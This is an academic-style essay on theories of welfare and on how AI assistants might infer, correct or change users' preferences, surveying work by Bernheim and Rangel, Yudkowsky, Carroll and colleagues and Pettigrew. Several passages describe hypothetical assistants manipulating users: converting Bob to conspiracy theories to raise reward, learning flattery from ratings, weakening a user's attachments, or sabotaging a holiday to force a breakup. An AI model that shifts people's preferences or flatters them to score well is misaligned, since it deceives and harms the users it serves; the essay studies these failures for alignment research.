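On an *objective-list theory*, some things, such as health, education and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. An assistant guided by such a theory would track how long Mara sleeps, whether she is learning anything and how often she sees her friends. It would not have to correct her desires, but somebody would have to write the list and decide how much each item counts.

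Critics also object that something can't be good for a person if it doesn't appeal to her at all. Railton thought that a person's good must be something she would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive. Sarch (2011) examines five arguments by Rosati for such a requirement and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, the objection needs better support, though list theorists still have to justify what they put on the list.

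| Theory | What the assistant would measure | Late videos | Further study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences, read from choices | what Mara picks | watching is usually better | no benefit |
| Informed preferences | what she favours with accurate information | sleep, if her considered judgment favours it | unclear until she knows more about it |
| Ideal adviser | what a fully informed Mara would want for her | probably sleep | depends on the lives open to her |
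| Genuine attraction | what appeals to her, now and later | sleep, if it allows more of what appeals to her | good if it would lead to more of what appeals to her |
| Hedonism | how she feels | sleep, if it gives her the better two days | good if it makes her life more pleasant |
| Objective list | health, knowledge, friendship and so on | sleep | good even if it never interests her |

If tiredness harms Mara more than the videos benefit her, sleep is probably better for her on every theory in the table except the first. Her assistant could then do more by finding out how her mornings go than by settling what welfare is. The theories disagree more about study. Suppose she would finish a degree, find it dull throughout and never use it. On a list theory that includes knowledge, the degree would still benefit her in some way, but on Heathwood's theory and on hedonism it would probably make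 her worse off.

The theories may not settle which job is better for Mara. She might keep changing her mind even with all the facts, because each job is better in some respects. A commenter on Gwern's outline suggests treating two lives as incomparable if some fully informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other. On that view, there may be no fact about which job is better for her.

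### What a person wants and what is good for her

Suppose Mara has saved £300 and asks the assistant to put it towards her sister's rent. She had been looking forward to spending it on a weekend away, which would do more for her own welfare. She knows all the relevant facts and would give the same instruction however long she reflected. If the assistant booked the weekend anyway, it would benefit her against her wishes, and she could reasonably be annoyed.

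Defining welfare as the satisfaction of all a person's informed preferences, including those about other people, would close this gap. Paying the rent would then be best for Mara by definition. But it would also be very hard to describe anyone as knowingly giving up some of her own good for someone else. Heathwood illustrates this with two friends who both crave the last slice of pizza. One lets the other have it, still craves it all evening and never regrets the decision. If welfare is getting what one most prefers, giving up the slice was in his own interest.

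Some philosophers count only desires about a person's own life. Heathwood thinks this leaves out too much, since a devoted fan is better off when her team wins. On his theory, giving away the slice is a sacrifice if the giver found keeping it more appealing, but it may not be one if he would have felt guilty eating it or was delighted to see his friend enjoy it. Paying the rent might be less of a sacrifice for Mara than it seems, because she would be glad to see her sister safe.

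In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, Sobel (1998) asks what we should promote on a person's behalf when we take her into account morally. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have almost always answered that we should promote her well-being. Mara's £300 shows one problem with that answer. Another is that someone has to choose a theory of welfare for her. If an assistant keeps suggesting courses because its developers included knowledge in their list of what makes a life good, it serves their idea of a good life, whether or not she shares it.

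Promoting whatever people want can also do harm, because some people want cruel things even when they are well informed. The economist John Harsanyi proposed not counting preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Heathwood finds it unclear whether Harsanyi meant that satisfying such a preference doesn't benefit the person who has it, or only that it shouldn't count when we add up everyone's welfare. If Mara would enjoy seeing a rival humiliated, the humiliation might make her evening better, but an assistant could still have good reason not to help.

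## Reconstructing what a person would want without error

Under an informed-preference theory, Mara's assistant should serve what she would want if she were not making a mistake. But it can observe only what she does and says, including her mistakes. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several procedures for inferring what she would want from this evidence, and the most cautious overrules her as little as possible.

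### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose judging people's welfare by their choices even when those choices are inconsistent. They distinguish a person's options from the *ancillary conditions* of her choice, such as the hour, the wording or which option is the default. These conditions can affect what she picks, but someone choosing on her behalf should not treat them as part of what she gets. They rank option x above option y if, in all the circumstances that count, she never chooses y when x is available.

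Suppose the assistant asks Mara at noon whether the player should switch off at midnight, and she picks sleep. At midnight she picks video. She has chosen each option when she could have had the other, so neither ranks above the other. Sleep ranks first if only the noon answer counts. Counting only her midnight choices would put video first if she watched every night, but she went to bed on two nights in ten, and a single exception is enough to prevent a ranking.

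Bernheim and Rangel treat the hour at which Mara chooses a video as an ancillary condition and accept that her choices at noon and midnight conflict. They could avoid the conflict by treating a video she chooses at noon and one she chooses at midnight as different goods, but they don't, because a video the assistant chose for her would then be a third good, and her own choices would be no guide to it.

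At noon Mara is far enough from temptation to think clearly, but she may appreciate what she would be giving up only at midnight. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice cannot settle which of her choices should count. Asking Mara does not help either, because she would have to answer in advance, and her answer would be one more choice made at a distance from temptation. The assistant would also need a reason to give that answer more authority than her other choices. If the reason were a further choice of hers, the assistant would need a reason to give that choice authority too.

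The rule is more useful when choices conflict only partly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Students who had first received the mug, and could sell it back, typically valued it at $7.12. Someone who gave both values would choose the mug over $2, and $8 over the mug, whether or not they had first received it. The rule therefore ranks those pairs, and leaves the mug unranked only against amounts between $3.12 and $7.12. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule's strict rankings never form a cycle, and that no other rule consistent with every admissible choice can rank more pairs.

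To rank the remaining pairs, one has to discard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. In their example, a man chooses one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, we should trust the choice he made after hearing the descriptions. They argue similarly that drug users' choices are unreliable near cues they associate with the drug, because repeated use disrupts how the brain forecasts rewards around those cues.

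By this standard, the assistant could ignore a night when Mara thought a one-hour video would last five minutes. But if she knows how long the video is and how tired she will be, her choice to watch it is not a mistake in Bernheim and Rangel's sense. They also consider keeping only choices that are consistent with each other, for example by dropping decisions a person makes in stages and keeping those she makes all at once. Mara decides all at once at both noon and midnight, so this rule would keep both choices. Any single choice is consistent with itself, and Bernheim and Rangel admit they have no general test for how large a consistent set has to be.

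### Preferences beneath the errors

Many behavioural economists are willing to correct more than this. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges", compare people's decisions with those they would make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The preferences behind these hypothetical decisions are *latent preferences*, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover them *preference purification*.

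Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers were inconsistent. The economists would fit a realistic model of choice to the answers, including how much the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses. They would then reset those two features to the values prescribed by expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and the doctor would use the corrected model to choose the treatment. The same method would remove Mara's present bias, but it would not be enough to determine what to recommend, because different values fit her choices equally well.

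Infante and colleagues raise the objection about an inner rational agent against this approach. They cite an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. It seems irrational for the hour of choosing to matter, but that doesn't show that the apple is the right choice and the Mars bar a mistake. A household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity does make a mistake, because the cheaper tariff is better by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

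Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. They ask whether SuperReasoner would be immune to this, and his extra abilities don't obviously imply that he would. He could remember every cake he had ever eaten and still think the one in front of him looked good. Perfect self-control would not settle Mara's case either, because it would let her carry out any decision she made, including a decision to stay up until two.

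Hausman's account of preference suggests one defence. He thinks a preference is a judgment about how options compare, given everything the person considers relevant. People can get such judgments wrong, so we can call a preference mistaken without implying that a second self got it right. In *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to him, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The econ within or the econ above* offers another defence, similar to Fumagalli's reply to Sugden. It relies on *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasoned her way to them.

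However, it is a weak requirement that a person's preferences fit together. Infante and colleagues give the Allais paradox as an example. Many people would take $500,000 for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they would also take a 10% chance of $2.5 million over an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory implies that they should change one of these choices, but it doesn't determine which. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* raises a worry, familiar from ideal-adviser theories, that satisfying the preferences of a perfectly rational self could leave the actual person unmoved.

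### Opportunity instead of satisfaction

Sugden thinks economists should stop trying to satisfy corrected preferences. In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, a review of Sugden's book, Collins explains that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a *contractarian* one. On a contractarian view, the test of an arrangement is whether each person could accept it as serving her own interests. Sugden measures those interests by opportunity, so people do better when they have more chances to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent.

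This approach suits Mara's indecision about work. The assistant could help her keep her present job and stay in touch with other employers, without deciding whether her March or her April answer was the real one. It could also tell her about an affordable course, which she would be free to ignore.

The midnight case is harder because the player has to do something when a video ends, whether that is starting the next one or switching off. Mara can reverse either default with one tap, so both leave her with the same options, and comparing her opportunities gives no reason to prefer one. Yet the savings plans showed how much a default can affect what people do. Letting Mara lock the player at noon would also give her one more option at noon and one fewer at midnight, so someone would have to decide whether her opportunities at noon or at midnight matter more.

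Having more options can also lead people to choose nothing. In an example that Bernheim and Rangel base loosely on an experiment, a shopper picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Some opportunities also matter more than others, since few people would trade access to a doctor for a thousand extra videos. Fanciullo briefly suggests concentrating on access to things like health, work, hobbies and social groups, because these tend to give people what genuinely attracts them. This is sensible, but it relies on a view about what makes people's lives go well, which Sugden's approach was meant to avoid.

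### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious correction, in which a very powerful AI system would act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The system would work out how people's current wishes would develop under those changes and act where the results agree. People's wishes about how to carry out the extrapolation would count too.

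Yudkowsky's proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but even for one person, the result could depend on the order in which changes are made. Suppose Mara wishes she were more loyal to the people she grew up with, few of whom went to university. If the system first makes her more loyal and then tells her what studying is like, she may see taking a course as a betrayal and refuse. If she learns about studying first, she may no longer see it as a matter of loyalty, and enrol. In both cases she knows the same facts and has become more like the person she wished to be. The system could cautiously act only where the two outcomes agree, much like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, but it would then have no advice for her about studying.

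Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, think Yudkowsky's proposal addresses the right problem, but they regard it as a list of things a method should do, which nobody has yet translated into a training objective or code. They also doubt that adding people's preferences about their own preferences would help, since these too could settle in many different ways. Charlie Steiner, commenting on their post, accepts that there are many possible end points and argues that plenty of them are good. In his view, any process said to have only one end point must favour it at some step.

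Jan_Kulveit replied that he worried less about the number of end points than about starting a process nobody understands. He would expect reasonable results from people who deliberated for thousands of years, but not from a series of language models that deliberated for as long and decided how to train their successors. Steiner conceded the point. Even if several idealised Maras would be fine, her assistant would still have to simulate her well enough to arrive at one of them.

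### People whose parts conflict

All these procedures aim to find out what Mara wants, as if that were one thing. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar instead model a person as parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, together with a process that turns those goals into action. The same model can describe a company or a country. "What Mara wants" could then mean what the process produces, what the parts want, or what a better process would produce. They argue that most proposals for aligning AI implicitly rely on one of these meanings, and they sort the implicit solutions into three groups.

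Some proposals would have a system satisfy whatever preferences the process produces, which for Mara means doing what she asks. This neglects the parts of her that lost out, and a capable system might also learn to change the balance between the parts. If she asked for help to get more work done, the system might infer that she would get more done if she cared less about her friends and family. It could then weaken those attachments, and she might be too busy with work to object.

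Other proposals serve the person's parts directly and combine their goals by some improved method, which can override the way the person actually makes decisions. In one of the post's examples, a user asks an assistant to find a nice holiday destination for two. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner debates, concludes that the user really wants to leave their partner, and books somewhere horrible to cause a break-up.

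The third solution is to train a large model on everything about the person, including her parts and how she combines them, and then make the whole model more powerful. This is roughly what happens when developers ignore the problem. Some goals may then gain influence just because they are easy to represent. The holiday example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that respecting Mara's parts can conflict with respecting her decisions.

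Letting the parts bargain would not necessarily be fair either. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar cite a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is efficient, meaning no party could do better without another doing worse, it must over time give more weight to whichever party best predicts what the machine observes. If the part of Mara that wants videos predicted her days more accurately, it would gain influence over how she spends her nights, even though better predictions don't make its goals more important.

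One commenter suggested giving up on values and having the system do what people say without causing damage. Jan_Kulveit answered that following instructions is already one of the implicit solutions, since a person's process produces the instructions. A strict ban on damage could also require the system to do nothing, because almost every action carries some risk.

### Aspirations and flaws

The most recent proposal for correcting people's preferences is *Position*, a workshop paper in which Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should align AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but they tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so systems trained on those ratings learn to flatter them. The paper also lists late-night video watching among the choices that products are designed to encourage.

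Kazeev and Phan propose a "floor" that no system may go below, whatever its users prefer. A system would aim for competence, measured by results instead of approval, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They make honesty a strict limit because a system that pursued only results would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating a runner's prospects to keep her training for a marathon. For the same reason, they reject any way of extrapolating people's wishes that might end up approving benevolent deception. Mara's assistant would not be allowed to exaggerate the harm of a short night to get her to bed.

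It is less clear that the floor would require the assistant to get Mara to bed at all. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which results count as success. They treat a choice between contested goals as a legitimate matter of values, and the floor leaves that choice open. Mara wants both rest and entertainment. The contrast between aspirations and flaws suggests that sleep should take priority, but none of the four requirements implies this.

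Someone also has to decide which preferences are flaws. Kazeev and Phan's test is whether a preference can be checked against an external standard. Accuracy can be checked against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They grant that adopting these standards belongs to a particular tradition, but point out that none of the standards depends on counting what a population prefers.

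The test works well for a false belief about vaccines but less well for another of the paper's examples, the belief, held by roughly 30% of adults worldwide, that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. An accurate system would report the evidence that hitting children harms their health. To conclude that parents should stop, it would also have to rank the child's health above obedience, and no measurement can establish that ranking.

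Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. They see no need for a new institution, because public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. This means the people who write the benchmarks decide first, and everyone else can then object. But ordinary preference training is not very democratic either, since its results depend on whose opinions a developer paid to collect.

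### The decision the data cannot make

An assistant could use the same noon answers and midnight choices to recommend sleep, recommend video or make no recommendation. The result depends on which choices it counts, what it treats as an error, the order in which it improves Mara, and how much weight it gives each part of her. More data about Mara would not settle these questions, because the answers determine what the data are evidence of.

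Some of these decisions are easy to defend, such as discarding a choice that a man made because he couldn't read in the dark. Discarding Mara's midnight choices is more controversial, because she may fully understand them. It assumes that what a person wants from a distance has more authority than what she wants in the moment, which a reasonable person could deny. Bernheim and Rangel suggest provisionally marking doubtful choices as suspect, then checking how the conclusions change when they are excluded. For Mara, this check would show that the case for sleep depends entirely on excluding her midnight choices, so a developer who wants the assistant to recommend sleep has to defend excluding them.

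## Which preferences to serve when the system can change them

Mara's assistant could also change what she wants. Every morning she regrets staying up late. An assistant that aims to leave her satisfied could end the regret by helping her get to bed earlier, or by showing her videos, over a few weeks, about people who thrive on five hours' sleep. If the videos convinced her, her choices and statements would no longer conflict, and she would probably be happier with the assistant than before.

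*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified at the time she made the request. A developer has to decide whether the assistant should serve her earlier preferences or her later ones.

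### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. In Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP), the person has a *cognitive state* θ at each step, and each θ has its own reward function. θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions affect both θ and the outside situation s. Theepression T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that s and θ become s′ and θ′ after action a.

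A person in one state can also evaluate what happens to her in another. For example, when she is sober, she may have firm opinions about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural view.

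| Scores for one step | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Converted Bob wants the system to always show it to him, even if he stops being one. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

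Suppose the system scores each step by the view Bob holds at that moment. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 30, so the system converts him. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so it leaves him alone. Natural Bob would score the three steps of conspiracy theories at −300.

The total of 100 combines points from two different Bobs, and it is unclear whether a point from one is worth a point from the other. Choices cannot settle this, because they reveal differences in value only up to the unknown factor β, which may differ between the two Bobs. Dividing all of converted Bob's scores by five would not change his preferences, but converting him would then raise the total only over thirteen steps or more. If we divided his scores by ten, converting him would never raise the total.

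Adding up scores from different moments can even override a preference that a person holds throughout. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20, so she prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. But over three steps, a system that maximises the total score influences her twice and then stops, for a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 if it never influences her. The total is higher only because she gives both options higher scores after being influenced.

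One might object that −100 is too mild a score if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, and that his score should be lower the longer the conversion would last. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop adjusting them.

### Eight objectives

To get a definite answer, a developer has to specify whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this. In the table, r(t, θ) is the score that a person in state θ gives to what happens at step t. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end. The last column assumes that Bob starts with his natural view and that the system plans at least three steps ahead, except under the myopic objective.

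| Objective | What the system maximises | Motive | Failure | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(t, θ_t) | whoever lives through a moment should judge it | it can pay to turn people into ones who give higher scores | converts him |
| Final reward | Σ r(t, θ_H) | people judge best in hindsight | earlier objections count for nothing | converts him |
| Initial reward | Σ r(t, θ₀) | a system that ignores later views should have no reason to change them | can hold people to their starting view, or make them miserable for its sake | leaves him alone |
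| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ if the system does nothing) × r(t, θ) | people should be free to change as they would have anyway | gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence | leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(t, θ_t), using only policies that leave the natural course of θ unchanged | this rules out influence | may leave the system little to do | leaves him alone |
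| Myopic reward | r(t, θ_t) for the next step only | a system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable | leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(t, θ*), where θ* is the view the developer considers correct | one view may be the right one | someone has to choose it | depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | no single sum; every state Bob could reach must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | no version of the person should lose | often allows only inaction | leaves him alone |

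Developers already use methods that resemble some of these, usually without choosing between them. Recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, because they count clicks as they happen. The usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. Under final reward, converting Bob is worthwhile even over a single step, because converted Bob rates that step 100 and an unconverted Bob would rate inaction only 10. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and deception by language models may have the same cause. Methods that correct for cognitive biases, and Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, are forms of privileged reward. These matches are loose and depend on assumptions such as what counts as one step.

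### Lock-in

Leaving Bob alone is the best policy under initial reward only because he starts with his natural view. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when developers learned his reward function, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later lost interest on his own, it would try to draw him back in, because it would still be optimizing for his old preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because if the system kept him convinced, he would ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

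They also give a more ordinary example, in which Charlie uses a therapy chatbot whose developers learned his preferences when he approved of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them. Lock-in could affect Mara's attitude to study in a similar way. An assistant that held her to her lifelong lack of interest would have no reason to mention an affordable course. If she became curious on her own, it could even have a reason to distract her.

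Lock-in can also happen without any planning by the system. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values and, by acting on them, pulls her back towards what it has learned. Without the influence of friends and random variation, their equations are:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

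change in M = λ(V − M)

V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's estimate of them, and E for the values that would serve her best in her present circumstances. The parameter α sets how strongly the assistant influences her, w how fast she learns from experience, and λ how fast the assistant updates its estimate.

If the user's circumstances change at a steady speed v, the assistant's estimate settles v/λ behind her values, and her values settle (v/w)(1 + α/λ) behind her circumstances. So if α is twice λ, her values trail her circumstances by three times as much as they would without an assistant. In Carroll and colleagues' version of lock-in, the system keeps Bob's preferences from changing because that maximises its objective. In this model, the assistant slows the change in its user's values only because it acts on an outdated estimate of them.

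Tomašev and colleagues also describe a *trust trap*. In their model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values, even if those values fit the world badly. Mara and her assistant could agree for years that study isn't for her, and that agreement would keep her relying on it. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people and circumstances change, and a higher λ does shorten the lag in their equations.

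However, the model assumes that some set of values fits a person's circumstances best and that experience moves her towards it. If everyone around Bob took up conspiracy theories, and believing them too made his life easier, his conversion would count as successful adaptation. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claim for this standard, and they note that resisting one's society can be morally necessary. A fast-learning assistant would also adapt quickly to Bob's changed preferences if somebody else had manipulated him.

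### Looking less far ahead

Converting Bob benefits the system only from the third step, so a developer might limit the system to planning two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon can put some kinds of influence out of reach because they take too many steps, and can leave too little time for others to make up for their initial loss of reward. But it can also make the system overlook the long-term downsides of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that plans one step at a time chooses clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

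The best planning horizon for preventing one kind of influence may encourage another. A platform that plans further ahead to avoid clickbait might learn to make its users addicted. Even with only one kind of influence, the incentive to influence users can reverse more than once as the horizon lengthens. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, continuing below zero, while inaction gains 1 point a step. Influence scores higher than inaction if the system plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, but not if it plans for fewer or more.

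They also prove a more general result about cases with two possible views, where the person can't return to the first once she has left it. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if her long-run average score per step would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a platform chooses each video for Mara by predicting how long she will watch that evening. It picks one video at a time and never plans a sequence. But it learns to predict from evenings that earlier versions shaped, and with each round of retraining it gets better at picking videos that lead to long evenings. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining arrives at the same policy as planning for the whole evening. They add that real platforms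 depart from the assumptions behind this result, and that researchers have not yet studied how much this matters.

### What every version of a person could accept

Some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence people. Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow good influence without defining what makes influence legitimate. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. The system picks one of these policies that is also *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other would score higher under one reward function without scoring lower under another.

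In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the system can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the system encouraged. But whether still stuck, a cook or a teacher, Taylor would consider staying stuck the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

For Bob, only inaction satisfies the rule, because natural Bob loses 110 points every time the system shows him a conspiracy theory. Most people would welcome that result, but the same rule would often stop an assistant from doing anything useful. Mara's assistant would go against her April view by persuading her to change jobs and against her March view by persuading her to stay. Unlike Taylor, she may not think remaining undecided is worse than either choice.

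ParetoUD also rules out actions that a user would object to only if manipulated. Suppose the assistant could convince Mara that her doctor wants to poison her. If she believed this, she would object to a reminder about her next appointment, so the reminder fails the test, even though the assistant has never tried to convince her. A more persuasive system can bring about more views, so ParetoUD may permit it fewer actions. A developer could exclude absurd views, but would then be deciding which influence is legitimate after all. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that this kind of caution makes alignment trivial unless developers also have a standard for judging changes in preference.

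What counts as inaction is also unclear for many systems. A video platform has to put something on the screen. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it, and they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. When one of Mara's videos ends, inaction could mean that the player switches off or that it carries on as usual, and her wants might develop differently in the two cases. Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward depend on the same baseline. They also protect whatever would have happened without the system, including how Mara was influenced by what adults told her about study and by the colleague who wants her job.

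### The poet and the musician

Philosophers discussed changing preferences long before anyone built such systems. Parfit (1984) described someone who had always wanted to be a poet but then changed his mind. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives a similar example. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has completely lost that desire and is now committed to studying particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place to study physics. It is hard to see why she should join the band to fulfill an ambition she no longer has.

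If past desires stop mattering once they are gone, a system should always go by the person's present view. It would have to leave natural Bob alone, but if someone else converted him, it would have to give him all the conspiracy theories he asked for. That makes Bob's objection too easy to remove. One could reply that Blandine's ambition probably depended on her continuing to enjoy music, while natural Bob's wish was explicitly about what should happen if he changed. A system could treat such a wish as an advance instruction, but it would then need to decide how long the instruction lasts, since Bob might also come to believe something unusual for good reasons.

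Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example to show that even a person's present view can be a poor guide. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to, but once he became a poet he would hate it and score each step at −10. Under initial reward, the assistant gets him to write and keeps him writing, because the ambitious Derek would have approved. Under final reward, the best plan is to have him write until the last step and then stop, so that he regains his ambition in time to approve of what he did.

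Real-time reward converts Bob but leaves Derek alone. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone without a developer having to pick the right privileged view for each. Carroll and colleagues consider leaving Derek alone acceptable, but they invite readers to disagree. Someone might reasonably think that a good friend would have encouraged him to write.

### Averaging over a person's selves

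Pettigrew is interested in the problem partly because he struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends more than he expected to value time with a child, but he had seen friends' priorities reverse when they became parents. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he proposes treating himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. He argues that a person should choose by a weighted average of what these selves value.

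In one of his examples, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She now values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so conservation would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. If she goes by her present values, she should choose conservation. If she goes by how well each job would suit the person she would be while doing it, she should join the police. If she averages her present and future values, the answer depends on how much weight she gives each.

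One way to apply this to Bob is to judge each policy by the Bobs who would exist under it. If the system does nothing for three steps, there are only natural Bobs, who score the whole period at 30. If it converts him, the present Bob scores the period at −300 and the two later Bobs score it at 300 each. With equal weights, the average is 100, so the system should convert him. Doing nothing scores higher only if the present Bob gets more than 45% of the weight. Over a longer period, the later Bobs would outnumber him even more.

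This calculation again assumes that points from different Bobs are comparable. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to that problem and the second half of his book to setting the weights. His theory is also about how people should choose for themselves. Aneri can't avoid influencing which future self she will have, but a system choosing for Bob could create the selves whose scores then justify its choice. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) similarly asks whether AI companions should cater to users' immediate preferences or challenge them for the users' long-term benefit. It presents this as a dilemma and offers no weights.

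### Experiences that change people

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences are *transformative*. They teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, and they may also change what she values. Becoming a parent can do both. Tomašev and colleagues cite Paul to argue that an assistant should not hold people to their current values, because doing so might keep them from experiences that would change those values.

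Bob's score of −100 is therefore partly a guess, because he has never been a conspiracy theorist. His ignorance is not a reason for the system to convert him, though. Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience because they want to discover what it is like, and Bob has no such wish. But Mara might want to discover whether she likes studying. Her assistant could offer her a single evening class, which would give her some of the experience without committing her to a degree.

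Paul and Cass Sunstein have also questioned a popular test for nudges, which counts a nudge as legitimate if the person being nudged judges it to be so. Pettigrew explains in a paper on nudging that someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values. Converted Bob would approve of his conversion for this reason. Pettigrew proposes a different test based on his weighted average, so a nudge's legitimacy also depends on the weights.

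### Satisfying preferences and creating them

A *preference-affecting* view avoids this problem. It holds that satisfying the preferences people already have is good, but that a system adds no value by creating new preferences and then satisfying them. The idea comes from population ethics, where the philosopher Jan Narveson favoured making existing people happy but was neutral about creating new happy people.

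The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would replace all these desires with a taste for things like mindless work and watching television. The pill would make him more satisfied over his lifetime, so theories that measure welfare by total satisfaction imply that it would be good for him. On a preference-affecting view, the pleasures of his new life don't compensate for abandoning what he now cares about.

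This is the most direct explanation of why the system should leave Bob alone. Converted Bob's 200 points come from a preference that would not exist without the system, so they don't count in favour of converting him, while natural Bob's objection still counts against it. This verdict doesn't require comparing the two Bobs' points. Declaring their points incomparable would not be enough, because we would then have no reason to regret Bob becoming a conspiracy theorist by accident.

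The view is less helpful once Bob has been converted. If only his current preferences count, the system should keep showing him conspiracy theories. The result is the same if we count only preferences that will exist whatever the system does next, because his natural view will return only if the system stops. The system could avoid this by also counting what Bob wanted before his conversion, but then Blandine's old wish to be a musician might count too.

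Education also counts for little on a preference-affecting view. If a teacher gives a child a lasting love of the cello, the child's later enjoyment of it isn't a reason for the lessons unless it serves something the child already wanted. Similarly, Mara's assistant could recommend a course because she is bored at work, but not because she would come to love studying.

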